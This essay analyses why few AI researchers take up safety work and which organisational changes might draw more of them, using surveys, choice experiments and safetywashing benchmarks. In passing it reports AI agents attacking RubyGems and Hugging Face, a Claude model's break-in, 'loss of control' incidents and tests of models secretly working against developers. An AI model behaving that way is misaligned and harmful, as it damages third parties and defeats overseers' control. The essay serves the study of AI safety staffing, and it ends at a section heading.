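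People who know less about AI risk may change their minds more readily. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued at a Harvard event in March 2026 that advanced AI threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then responded with counterarguments. Of the roughly 180 people who attended, 89 answered the same questions before and after. Kestin and Soares (2026) report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that the median estimate of the risk rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band.

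| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The unawareness explanation predicts this pattern, since people with more to learn moved further. But before the talk, familiarity didn't correlate significantly with people's estimates, so unawareness doesn't seem to have been keeping them low. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and there was no comparison group. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to report higher estimates, although the poll was anonymous.

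Experiments on AI researchers themselves are scarcer. Field's experiment, in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, had only about a ninth as many participants per reading as the calculation above requires. Field promised not to collect personal information, which may have encouraged honest answers but also means nobody can check whether any participant later changed jobs.

Evidence from other fields suggests that beliefs change more easily than careers. In *Chasing the academic dream* (Ganguli, Gaulé and Vuletić Čugalj, 2022), doctoral students in chemistry greatly overestimated their chances of a permanent academic post. The experimenters told some of them how many earlier graduates of each department had got one. A year later, these students had more accurate beliefs and somewhat different career preferences. Two years after the experiment, Ganguli and colleagues found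 no effect on the students' careers.

The study's entry in the AEA RCT Registry describes a design that accounts for classmates sharing the figures with each other. At some universities every student received the figures, at others none did, and at the rest only some did. Researchers can measure how far the information spread by comparing students at the mixed universities who did not receive the figures with students at universities where nobody did.

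According to UMass Amherst, Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the students may have been too far into their training to change course easily, and that personal stories might work better than abstract numbers. AI researchers can switch more easily because the two kinds of work use similar skills. But undergraduates can switch easily too, and Owen (2022) ran a similar experiment in *College Major Choice and Beliefs about Relative Performance*, a study of 5,700 undergraduates. Owen told students in introductory science courses how they ranked against their classmates. Their beliefs became more accurate, but their choice of courses and degree subjects hardly changed.

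If AI researchers behave like these students, an experiment that measures only beliefs will exaggerate how much information can do for staffing.

### Putting a price on each feature of a job

In a choice experiment, people would repeatedly choose between two invented job offers that vary in features such as salary, computing power, job security, freedom to publish, and whether the work is safety or capability research. Six features with three possible values each make 729 possible jobs, so each person would see only a random selection. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) explains that the method assumes people choose the option with the highest total value to them, which lets analysts infer the value of each feature from many choices.

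Researchers usually predict these choices with the formula that OpenAI and DeepMind used to build a reward model, but they use the values of two jobs instead of the scores of two clips.

Suppose the results show that an extra $100,000 in annual salary adds 0.5 to a job's value, doubling the computing power adds 0.8, and working on safety instead of capability adds 0.3. Doubling the computing power is then worth an extra $160,000 a year (0.8 / 0.5 × $100,000), and working on safety is worth $60,000. The table shows how often researchers would choose a safety job over an otherwise identical capability job.

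| Terms of the safety job | Chance of choosing it |
|---|---|
| Same pay and computing | 57% |
| Same pay, half the computing | 38% |
| $250,000 less pay, same computing | 28% |

Such results would support the incentive explanation, because researchers would prefer safety work on equal terms but usually turn it down on worse ones. If the value of safety work were −1 instead, only 27% would choose it on equal terms, and the average researcher would want an extra $200,000 to do it. That would fit the overestimation explanation only if the same people also gave low estimates of the risk, since they might otherwise just find the work dull.

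Combining this method with the three texts would also let researchers measure the effect of information in dollars. If reading about an unfamiliar failure raised the value of safety work from 0.3 to 0.6, it would influence job choice as much as a $60,000 raise.

Choice experiments collect a lot of data from each person. In *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026), 1,725 people with hiring experience each compared 10 to 15 pairs of job candidates, which produced 22,195 comparisons. At that rate, 150 AI researchers could produce about 1,900 comparisons. These would measure the researchers' preferences more precisely, but they wouldn't make the group more representative. Using language models to simulate the missing researchers wouldn't solve this. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) evaluated simulated respondents of this kind and reports bias in several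 dimensions.

Having to choose also makes it harder to give answers that merely sound respectable. A researcher can pick a capability job with a higher salary and more computing power without saying that she cares more about money than about safety. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) used this approach from the applicants' side. It asked people to choose eight times between two hiring systems that differed in six ways, including how often they wrongly rejected qualified applicants.

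The nearest precedent among AI professionals is a survey by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology about working on US Department of Defense projects, reported in *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020). Of those who answered, 38% viewed such work positively, 39% were neutral and 24% viewed it negatively. The survey shows that some AI professionals will say which projects they are willing to work on, but only 160 people responded out of the several thousand who were sent it.

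### Job moves after the July 2026 incidents

A study of real job moves would avoid the problem of invented offers. It could compare moves before and after the incidents of July 2026, which gave researchers striking news about risk without immediately changing most of their salaries. It would need a comparison group, because moves to safety might have become more common anyway.

A difference-in-differences study could estimate how the incidents affected the share of capability researchers who moved to safety work. In a hypothetical example, that share rose from 2% in the six months before the incidents to 5% in the six months after at OpenAI and Anthropic, and from 2% to 3% at other companies. The estimated effect is the first rise minus the second, or two percentage points. This method assumes that without the incidents, both groups would have changed by the same amount.

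Even this large effect could be due to chance. With 600 people in each group, the estimate would range from about −0.7 to +4.7 points after accounting for the margin of error. Researchers at every company also read the same news, and if it affected both groups, the comparison would underestimate its effect.

Timing is another difficulty. OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, a library of software packages, in May, but outside researchers disclosed this only on 11 September, according to Rai's *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (2026). Two days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed another break-in by a Claude model, which happened in January. Some staff may have known of such incidents months before the public did, so the period before July can't be assumed to be free of their influence.

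Researchers were also changing jobs for other reasons. In June several leading Google researchers left for Anthropic or OpenAI. The Decoder's *Google keeps losing top AI researchers to rivals* suggests that valuable shares were one likely cause, since both companies were preparing to go public. It also cites an analysis that found Google DeepMind engineers moved to Anthropic eleven times as often as Anthropic's moved to DeepMind. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) adds that one major departure can set off others. When ten people follow a former manager to a safety team, their moves are closer to a single decision than to ten independent ones.

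Public resignations also need careful sorting. Jacob Coxon was an expert in pretraining, so his resignation from Anthropic counts as the loss of a capability researcher. He told NPR that his concerns came from seeing how fast AI systems were improving, although he also cited the attack on Hugging Face as a warning. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team around the end of August to join METR. Benton (2026) writes in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. His move reduced Anthropic's safety staff by one but didn't take him out of the field. Departures over safety had also begun well before July. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* describes two in one week in February.

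Counting only moves into safety work wouldn't separate the wish to do that work from the chance to do it. Companies changed their staffing after the incidents, so more moves could mean that they had opened more posts. Records of internal transfer requests would help, because they also cover people who wanted to move but couldn't. If requests rose sharply but moves didn't, hiring limits would be the likely reason.

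### Applicants and time to fill posts

Researchers could test the hiring-limit explanation more directly by using hiring records to count the qualified applicants per post. Fellowships attract many applicants, but those totals don't show how many people an AI company would want to hire. If 400 people apply for one post, 40 pass the technical tests and the company hires someone within three weeks, there are probably too few posts. If only two of the 400 pass and the post stays open for seven months, there are too few qualified people at the salary offered.

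The study would need to compare these figures with those for capability posts at the same company and level. Taking seven months to fill a safety post suggests a shortage specific to safety only if similar capability posts fill faster. The study would also have to use the same standard throughout for who counts as qualified, because a company with hundreds of applicants may raise its requirements until only two people meet them.

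Public job listings don't show how many people organisations hire, since one listing may lead to several hires or none. A contributor to the forum discussion *New talent is coming to AI safety* proposes that organisations recruit jointly and keep lists of candidates they have already approved. Researchers could use these lists to directly count the people who were good enough to hire but had no post.

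### Scoring past warnings

Checking old warnings against later events would test whether people who warn of AI risk overestimate it. Someone would have to collect dated forecasts, including forgotten ones, and have judges decide which came true without knowing who made them. No such study of AI safety warnings appears to exist.

A common measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. For example, a worried researcher might give each of ten possible incidents a 30% chance, while a sceptic gives each 2%.

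| Incidents that happened | Worried researcher's score | Sceptic's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 0.130 | 0.096 |
| 2 of 10 | 0.170 | 0.192 |

A handful of forecasts can't show much about who is more accurate, because one more incident changes who looks better. The July break-in would count in favour of people who had given such an event a high probability beforehand, but it couldn't by itself show that they were generally well calibrated.

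Many famous warnings also can't be scored. In 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but it gave no date or probability. No one could score a correct forecast of extinction, and a warning that leads a company to fix the danger in time may look like a false alarm.

Sceptics' forecasts need the same treatment. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* describes old arguments that dismissed the danger because getting billions of dollars of computing would take "magic". Companies later got it by ordinary means. This account comes from someone who worries about AI and may remember the sceptics' weakest arguments most readily. A systematic collection would also include the objections that proved right.

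Such scores would help to judge the overestimation explanation's claim about risk, but they can't show why a particular researcher chose her job.

### Estimating how many risks remain undiscovered

The frequency of surprises gives a rough estimate of how often new ones will come. I. J. Good published the best-known method in 1953, building on work by Alan Turing. Suppose a company has recorded 100 incidents and sorted them into types, and 12 of the incidents are the only ones of their type. The estimated chance that the next incident will be of a new type is

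12 / 100 = 12%

Twelve of the 100 incidents were each the only one of their type. Whichever incident came last, it would have been a surprise only if it was one of those 12.

The estimate is imprecise with so few incidents. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) gives an upper bound of 0.618 / n on its worst-case average squared error for n incidents. With 100 incidents, the typical error could be as large as about eight percentage points, so the true chance could easily be 5% or 20%.

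The method already works on AI agents. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) applied a version of it to about 5,000 real coding sessions. They sorted the failures into 538 types and repeatedly drew sessions at random, as if testing a new system. The chance that the next session would reveal a new type of failure fell slowly from about 15% to below 10%.

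A developer who checks this figure after every test and stops as soon as it looks low will sometimes stop because of luck. Li and colleagues therefore calculate an upper limit that stays valid no matter when the developer stops. With a 5% risk of error, the developer needed about 3,000 sessions on average to show that the chance was below 10%. Letting a cheaper AI judge do much of the labelling cut the number of carefully checked sessions to about 900, but raised the total to almost 9,000.

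Two teams searching independently for flaws can provide another estimate. If one finds 30 flaws, the other finds 24, and 12 are the same, the second team has found 40% of the first team's flaws. If it found the same share of all flaws, its 24 are 40% of the total:

30 × 24 / 12 = 60

*Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes how to use a method known as the Lincoln index to estimate how many security flaws in a program remain undiscovered. One team looks for flaws and leaves them unfixed, and another team then tests the same program. Suppose one team finds 30 flaws, the other finds 24, and 12 of these are the same. The estimated total is 30 × 24 / 12 = 60. The teams have found 42 different flaws between them (30 + 24 − 12), so about 18 remain undiscovered.

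The calculation underestimates the number of flaws if the teams think alike, because people with the same training and tools tend to find and miss the same flaws. Suppose there are 60 flaws, but the teams share 20 discoveries instead of 12. The estimate drops to 36, and only two flaws seem to be left to find when there are actually 26. Safety teams at different AI companies may be alike in this way, since people move between them and read the same papers. If the teams deliberately divide the work, the calculation overestimates the number of flaws. With only six shared discoveries, the estimate would be 120.

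New capabilities undermine both methods. *Vulnerability Forecasting* warns that the estimate may have little value if programmers change the software quickly, because they add new flaws while the testers are counting the old ones. Similarly, Good and Turing's method assumes that future incidents will come from the same source as past ones. If half of next year's incidents involved a new kind of agent, and 40% of those were of new types, the overall chance would be 26% instead of 12%:

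0.5 × 12% + 0.5 × 40% = 26%

Li and colleagues can correct for a change in the tasks people give a system, but only if they know how much more common each task will be. Nobody can know this for tasks that no earlier model could attempt.

Incidents that influence one another are also hard to count. If a company's log listed each of the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face as a separate incident, along with the 100 other incidents, the 12 unique incidents would make up only 1.5% of the log. The company would then seem to have little left to discover. Li and colleagues leave groups of interacting agents to future work.

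Both estimates measure how many surprises remain but not how much harm those surprises could do. A 1% chance of a new failure is reassuring if the failure might delete a file, but not if it might kill millions of people. The estimates also describe what a company as a whole has overlooked. To test the unawareness explanation, researchers would still need to find out what individual capability researchers know and whether learning more would change the work they choose.

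### A study one company could run

In the most informative feasible study, one company would make real offers to 400 of its capability researchers to spend three months on a safety team at their present salary. A few weeks before the offers, the researchers would give forecasts and complete a short choice experiment. The experiment would measure how much pay matters to them, since the company could hardly vary pay at random among its own staff.

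A coin toss would decide whether each offer came on ordinary terms or with guaranteed computing, equal credit towards promotion and the right to return to the old job. A second toss would decide whether the researcher first read about a familiar failure or an unfamiliar one. This would make four groups of 100, but each comparison would use all 400 people. To test the better terms, for example, the experimenters would compare the 200 people who received them with the 200 who didn't, which is enough to detect a rise in acceptances from 10% to 20%. Reliably testing whether the unfamiliar failure had a greater effect when the terms were better would take about four times as many people.

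If the better terms raised acceptances, that would support the incentive explanation. If the unfamiliar failure raised them, that would support the unawareness explanation. If 80 people accepted and the safety teams could take only 40, hiring limits would be holding back the other 40. The company could choose among the 80 by lottery, then compare the winners and losers a year later to see whether three months of safety work had led to a lasting move. If few accepted in any group, the overestimation explanation would be more plausible, especially if the people who refused had given low estimates of risk that later proved accurate. They might also have refused because they liked their present work, so the study should ask them why they refused.

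Forty researchers working for three months is ten person-years of work, or about $6.75 million at the midpoint of Anthropic's salary range for RL engineers. A company that moved about 150 engineers after the July incidents could probably manage this.

Confidentiality would be harder to arrange. Managers would have to know who accepted an offer, but they shouldn't see anyone's forecasts or answers to the choice experiment. An outside body could hold those records, follow people who left the company and publish only group totals. The company could remove secret technical details before publication, but it should agree in advance not to suppress the results.

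A company that agreed to all this would probably care more about safety than most, so its results might not apply to its rivals. If no company agreed, the best alternative would be a choice experiment with about 150 researchers recruited privately from several companies. It could estimate how much they value pay and computing, but not how many would actually move or how many posts would be open to them.

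## Which organisational changes could draw more researchers into safety work?

Whether an organisational change draws more researchers into safety work depends on why only a small share of them do it now. Raising pay achieves little if a company has no safety posts to fill, while new posts will stay empty if nobody wants them on the terms offered.

| Change | How it could bring people into safety work | Explanation it relies on |
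|---|---|---|
| Reserved budget or computing | Pays for posts and experiments that managers might otherwise cut | Hiring limits, incentives |
| Equal pay and promotion criteria | Removes the personal cost of choosing safety | Incentives |
| Rotation between teams | Shows capability researchers unfamiliar failures and trains future supervisors | Unawareness, hiring limits |
| Independent reporting lines | Shields safety staff from managers whom the company judges on launches | Incentives |
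| Power to delay releases | Gives safety posts more influence | Incentives |
| Safety cases before training continues | Makes the company need safety staff in order to proceed | Hiring limits |
| Embedded outside evaluators | Adds people outside the company's headcount and reveals missed hazards | Hiring limits, unawareness |
| Whistleblower protection | Lowers the cost of raising an alarm | Incentives |
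| Public staffing figures | Lets applicants compare employers | Incentives |

If the overestimation explanation is right, these changes could still fill safety teams, but many of the people would be more useful elsewhere.

### Reserved budgets and computing

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) proposed the best-known funding target in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which Science published in May 2024. They called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use, which they described as comparable to spending on capability. They justified the figure by the size of the stakes rather than calculating it from the cost of the research.

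A third of Anthropic's estimated spending on research computing in 2025 would have been about $1.4 billion, more than five times the cost of a 6% share. That money would allow for more safety posts, but a team with too few supervisors still couldn't grow. It would help most with work that needs extra computing more than extra staff. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives the example of monitoring AI systems while they run.

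The AI Futures Project suggests that the government could require companies to devote a set percentage of their computing to safety research, ideally research that outsiders can inspect. The think tank IFP would use policy to encourage companies to move computing and talent to safety or to new uses of existing AI, but only if automated AI research passed a risk threshold.

Forum contributor ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, proposes that companies commit to devoting 25% of their compute to safety by the time models score 205 on Epoch AI's capability index, where GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The threshold is based on a comparison with the Chernobyl disaster, which cost about $700 billion, more than 100 times as much as the costliest AI attack so far. If danger doubles with every five points, a 36-point rise multiplies it by about 150. The author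 admits that the doubling rule is inaccurate, so the threshold of 205 deserves little confidence. The more useful idea is that companies may agree more readily to a rule that costs them nothing yet.

All of these remain proposals. OpenAI's 20% pledge showed that outsiders can't enforce a share when they can't see the accounts. Companies may also hesitate to agree on a common share. Felstead lists restrictions on output among the antitrust concerns about joint safety work, and a pact between rivals to use less computing for products could look like such a restriction. Felstead suggests new legislation modelled on existing rules for joint research, or clearer guidance from regulators.

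In Gan's model of a single company, the company loses little by committing early to a constant share for safety work, even when nobody knows which safety methods will work. This holds provided that safety work doesn't also advance capability.

### Pay, promotion and rotation

OpenAI already advertises similar salaries for safety and capability work, so matching safety pay to capability pay would matter mostly at Anthropic. Raising the pay of 225 alignment researchers from the midpoint of their salary range to the midpoint for RL engineers would cost about $56 million a year. That is roughly 0.3% of Anthropic's annual spending on computing and infrastructure, based on its rate in the first half of 2026.

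Promotion criteria that give safety researchers equal prospects are hard to write because managers can't see the accidents that a safeguard prevented. Managers could instead judge the faults a researcher found, the quality of her experiments, and whether other teams adopted her methods. Job advertisements state salaries but not promotion criteria, so outsiders can't tell how equal the prospects are now.

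Rotation would place capability researchers on a safety team temporarily. If a company's 640 researchers each spent three months there every two years, 80 would be on safety teams at any time. If each needed a month to learn the work, the company would gain the equivalent of about 53 experienced people. The 80 would also need 20 supervisors, at four newcomers per supervisor, so rotation could worsen the shortage at first and ease it only once some newcomers stayed.

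The nearest real example is a set of transfers at Anthropic. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that by the end of November 2026 the company had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference. It was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. If all 100 were researchers, they would be about 16% of the estimated 640.

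The senior leaders may matter most, because they could supervise newcomers. The transfers also show that a company can enlarge its safety teams without first changing anyone's beliefs about risk. But Anthropic hasn't said how many people volunteered or how long they will stay. Some of the work is also security, which a profitable company needs anyway.

### Independence and the power to delay

Safety staff have an independent reporting line if they answer to someone whose success doesn't depend on launching products. OpenAI moved in the opposite direction in July 2026, when it put research and safety under one executive. In September, though, it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence along with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord's commitments as voluntary. These commitments cover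 internal controls, an internal team, outside assessment and an independent board committee.

Banking offers some evidence that independent risk managers make a difference. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored the strength of risk management at more than 70 of the largest US bank holding companies for the years 1995 to 2010. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive, was among its five best-paid executives, and was paid more relative to the chief executive. The score also took into account how experienced the board's risk committee was and how often it met.

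Banks with high scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, a lower risk of extreme losses, and better profits and share returns. One possible reason is that cautious banks hire powerful risk officers and would have done better anyway. Ellul and Yerramilli partly addressed this by comparing each bank with itself over time, but a bank's caution can change in the same year as its management.

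NASA's safety staff lacked independence when the space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. Foam from the fuel tank had damaged a wing at launch. Engineers asked for images of the wing during the flight, but managers didn't pursue the requests. The accident investigators recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the safety requirements and decide on every exception to them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would not manage schedules or costs.

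NASA created such an authority under its chief engineer. In 2006 the chief engineer and the head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might break off again. Their independence made the objection visible at the top of the agency but didn't give them a veto, and NASA's administrator overruled them. They didn't appeal, because the crew could shelter in the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged, and the flight ended safely.

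The shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia without losing another crew. This is weaker evidence for the reforms than it appears. NASA had lost two crews in the first 113 flights, and at the same rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been

(111 / 113)²² = 68%

Banks and NASA differ from AI companies in important ways. Banks make loans every day and can measure how many fail, and NASA's engineers could check a launch against written requirements. AI companies have few agreed requirements and no record of catastrophes to learn from. A bank's shareholders also bear much of the cost of a bad loan, while most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on outsiders. Since the number of safety staff was not measured in either case, both are better evidence for giving safety leaders authority than for enlarging their teams.

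Giving safety researchers the power to delay a release might still attract people who would otherwise expect executives to ignore them. At AI companies, that power still rests mostly with executives and boards. Anthropic paused general releases of new advanced models in November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, and began waiting 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. The company's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or required, to hold it back. Anthropic's pause was voluntary, so its executives can also end it.

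### Safety cases and outside evaluators

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are within acceptable limits. Makers of aircraft, medical devices and defence software already write them. Bengio and colleagues want AI developers to bear the same burden of proof, with governments setting the limits and outside auditors checking the arguments.

A company that can't continue training without a safety case has a commercial reason to hire people who can produce one. Suppose each week of delay costs $100 million and a safety case takes ten weeks. If 50 more safety researchers, at $1 million each per year, cut that to eight weeks, the company spends $50 million and saves $200 million. But it could save the same time by writing a weaker case, so requiring a safety case works only if reviewers can and will reject bad ones. Bengio and colleagues also propose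 making developers liable if their safety claims later prove false.

Sceptics have less reason to oppose this measure than a fixed safety share. Bengio and colleagues point out that if AI remains limited, developers will find it easier to show that it is safe. The measure therefore requires less work when there is less danger, whereas a company with a 20% quota must fill it even if the researchers have little to do.

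Anthropic came close to applying such a rule to itself in November 2026, when it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to meet higher safety and security standards. Mathur reports that no incident prompted the delay. Amodei also wants the law to require companies to assess risks before training a frontier model or using it internally, and to let regulators block either step if the risks are unacceptable.

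Congress had several other plans to consider. Khan (2026) recounts in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that early in June 2026 the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI, OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework, and Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had a bipartisan draft bill. Amodei was still proposing principles for legislation almost six months later.

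Outside evaluators have made faster progress because companies can let them in voluntarily. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators around the time of Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which argued for slowing capability research so that work on risk could keep up. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the evaluation, they may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished models, and talk to the researchers responsible, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

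METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo will test whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions. These evaluators could find hazards that employees missed. But they may not add many people to the field, because they recruit from the same small pool of researchers as the AI companies. METR, for example, hired Joe Benton from Anthropic.

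OpenAI chose these evaluators and can set the terms of their access. Bengio and colleagues want regulators to require companies to give outside auditors access from the start of a model's development, and to let them examine the model's internals and train it further. An evaluator with a legal right of access would have less reason to soften its findings to keep the company's cooperation.

### Speaking out and publishing staffing figures

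Whistleblower protection makes it safer for staff to report dangers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids AI developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a serious public danger. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for internal reports. The protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so a capability researcher who discovers a danger may have to rely on more general laws.

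Protecting staff who speak out probably has only a small effect on staffing. It helps people who want a safety job but fear having to choose between speaking out and their career, but not people who lack an offer or want more computing power. It may be more useful for making the other measures work, since staff are often the only people who know that a company has misreported its safety budget or withheld evidence from an evaluator.

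Outsiders can use evidence of safety incidents in court. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called 80 incidents of "loss of control", and accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety. The claims are unproven, but the lawsuit gives other companies a reason to keep better records and employ people to investigate incidents.

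Public staffing figures would let applicants compare employers. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei on how applicants can put pressure on companies. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

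Mowshowitz likes the approach but worries that candidates may praise Anthropic's practices to fit in. A rival could then overestimate how much those practices matter to recruits. The story also comes from the head of the company that benefits. But it suggests that companies might enlarge their safety teams to attract staff if applicants could see how large the teams were.

Anthropic intends to regularly report what share of its research computing goes to safety. A comparable report on staff would give the number of safety researchers, the total number of researchers, and how many people joined and left each group. It would also need to define each group, because otherwise applicants could be comparing one company's alignment researchers with another's content moderators.

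### Relabelling

The higher the stakes attached to the share of researchers who work on safety, the more a company gains by reclassifying existing work as safety research. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, of whom 50 work on safety, and must raise the share to 20%. It moves 30 capability researchers to safety and relabels another 120 who already improve its products with human feedback or protect its models from theft. It can now report 200 safety researchers, although only 30 people have changed jobs and the share under the old definition has risen from 5% to 8%.

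An auditor could expose this by applying the new definition to the previous year's staff. That year's count would then be 170 safety researchers, or 17%, and the rise would be three percentage points instead of 15. Companies often restate earlier figures this way when they change their accounting methods.

Companies can relabel results too, so regulators might not avoid the problem by measuring whether models are becoming safer. In *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren and colleagues tested whether common safety benchmarks measure anything different from general capability. They combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests into a single score, which captured about 71% of the variation between the models. They then compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark.

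| What a higher safety score means | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Better understanding of long texts, used to study supervision of advanced AI | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Better recognition of everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Fewer common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Answers closer to what people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Better answers to expert science questions, also used to study supervision | GPQA | 0.78 |
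| Less discrimination in decisions about people | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| More resistance to jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Less telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Less knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. A company could therefore expect to improve on the first five benchmarks just by training a larger model. On the last three, more capable models tended to do worse.

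The result can depend on the choice of measure, even within one subject. When Ren and colleagues used the Brier score to measure how well models judged their own uncertainty, its correlation with accuracy was 0.96. With a measure that isolates calibration, the correlation fell to 0.20. A company that wanted to report progress could choose the Brier score and show improvement just by making its models more accurate.

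Work can be relabelled as safety research without dishonesty. Ren and colleagues note that people tend to count any project by a safety team or a well-known safety researcher as safety work. Companies also want to look responsible, and researchers may describe ordinary projects in terms that appeal to safety funders. Google DeepMind, for example, reported part of a bias test among its safety results, although the test's creators had included that part only for comparison and its correlation with capability was 0.77.

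These correlations describe models from 2024 or earlier and may have changed since. Ren and colleagues had already found that some attacks designed to fool older models had come to measure little besides capability. AI companies now routinely cite GPQA as evidence of scientific reasoning, which supports Ren and colleagues' view of it. The July 2026 incidents involved much more capable models and also fit the finding that some kinds of bad behaviour don't disappear as models improve.

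A project can be worthwhile even if its benchmark correlates highly with capability. Fewer false answers can prevent harm, and researchers can still use the benchmark to compare two methods fairly on the same model. But a high correlation suggests that companies would have made much of the progress anyway. A benchmark with a low correlation still may not measure anything useful. Ren and colleagues recommend reporting the correlation with capability for every new safety benchmark, which would at least help readers see which results a larger model could produce by itself.

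Computing is easier to audit than research goals, but the same boundary causes problems. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job, including its type, user, model and data. Auditors would check the records, and the company would publish totals. They think strong auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat.

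That would be accurate enough to confirm the fall in their illustration, from 66% of computing for capability research to 20%, but might not be for a safety quota. If the error is 6% of all computing, it would exceed the estimated 3.6% of Anthropic's computing that safety work would have used in 2025. Anthropic's rule of counting mixed projects as capability work is a useful second defence.

### Should safety researchers join AI companies at all?

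Some critics object to drawing more safety researchers into these companies, even if the work is genuine. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, Remmelt Ellen argues that safety researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do more harm than good. According to Ellen, better methods for inspecting and aligning models help the companies sell more powerful ones, and research into dangerous capabilities can show colleagues how to build them. Ellen adds that managers can reassign safety staff to product work, and that a visible safety effort helps a company recruit idealistic capability researchers, influence politicians and win customers.

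Amodei's story about recruits supports part of this. If many people joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, some of them presumably work on capability. He presents this recruitment as a way to improve the whole industry, whereas Ellen would regard it as safety researchers helping companies hire for the AI race. Both effects could be real, and nobody has measured which is larger.

A representative of 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, replied that a job at one of these companies, even outside safety, can be the best step for some people. Another commenter replied that if a concerned researcher refuses the job, someone less skilled and less worried will take it, and the company will still use safety work to improve its image, only slightly less effectively. The same commenter argued that colleagues influence one another's beliefs, so an organisation with more worried people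 may become more careful, and that managers can easily dismiss a safety specialist's fears but find it harder to dismiss an engineer's.

Ellen answers that this treats the choice as an individual one. If career advisers and the wider safety community together stopped recommending these jobs, they would publicly signal that the companies hadn't kept their side of the bargain. A coordinated refusal could also leave posts empty, which one person's refusal rarely does.

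Senior safety researchers are harder to replace than junior ones. Hundreds of people compete for junior safety posts, so a junior researcher who turns one down changes little. A senior researcher who turns down a post may leave five places unfilled: her own and those of four people she could have supervised. The argument that someone else would take the job is therefore weakest for the people whom safety teams most need, and whose reputations would most help the company look responsible.

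The strongest reason to join an AI company is that some safety work requires access that outsiders don't have. A team inside OpenAI noticed an agent using a message board in May 2026, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Outsiders couldn't have read the records of that activity, and they can't study a model that a company uses internally but hasn't released unless the company allows it.

Embedded evaluators now have some of that access without being employees, which gives researchers who share Ellen's concerns another way to do the work. Such posts are still few and exist only where a company has agreed to them.

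## Does staffing still matter when AI systems do much of the research?

In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents at a time were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, nearly six for every person the company employed. Counting the share of staff who work on safety leaves out all of these agents. How much safety research a company does now depends on its people, the computing they can use, and what the company tells its agents to do. A team of 30 researchers with 300 agents may run more experiments than a team of 60 without any, and a manager could switch the 300 agents to capability work overnight without changing anyone's job title.

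### How much of the research Claude leads

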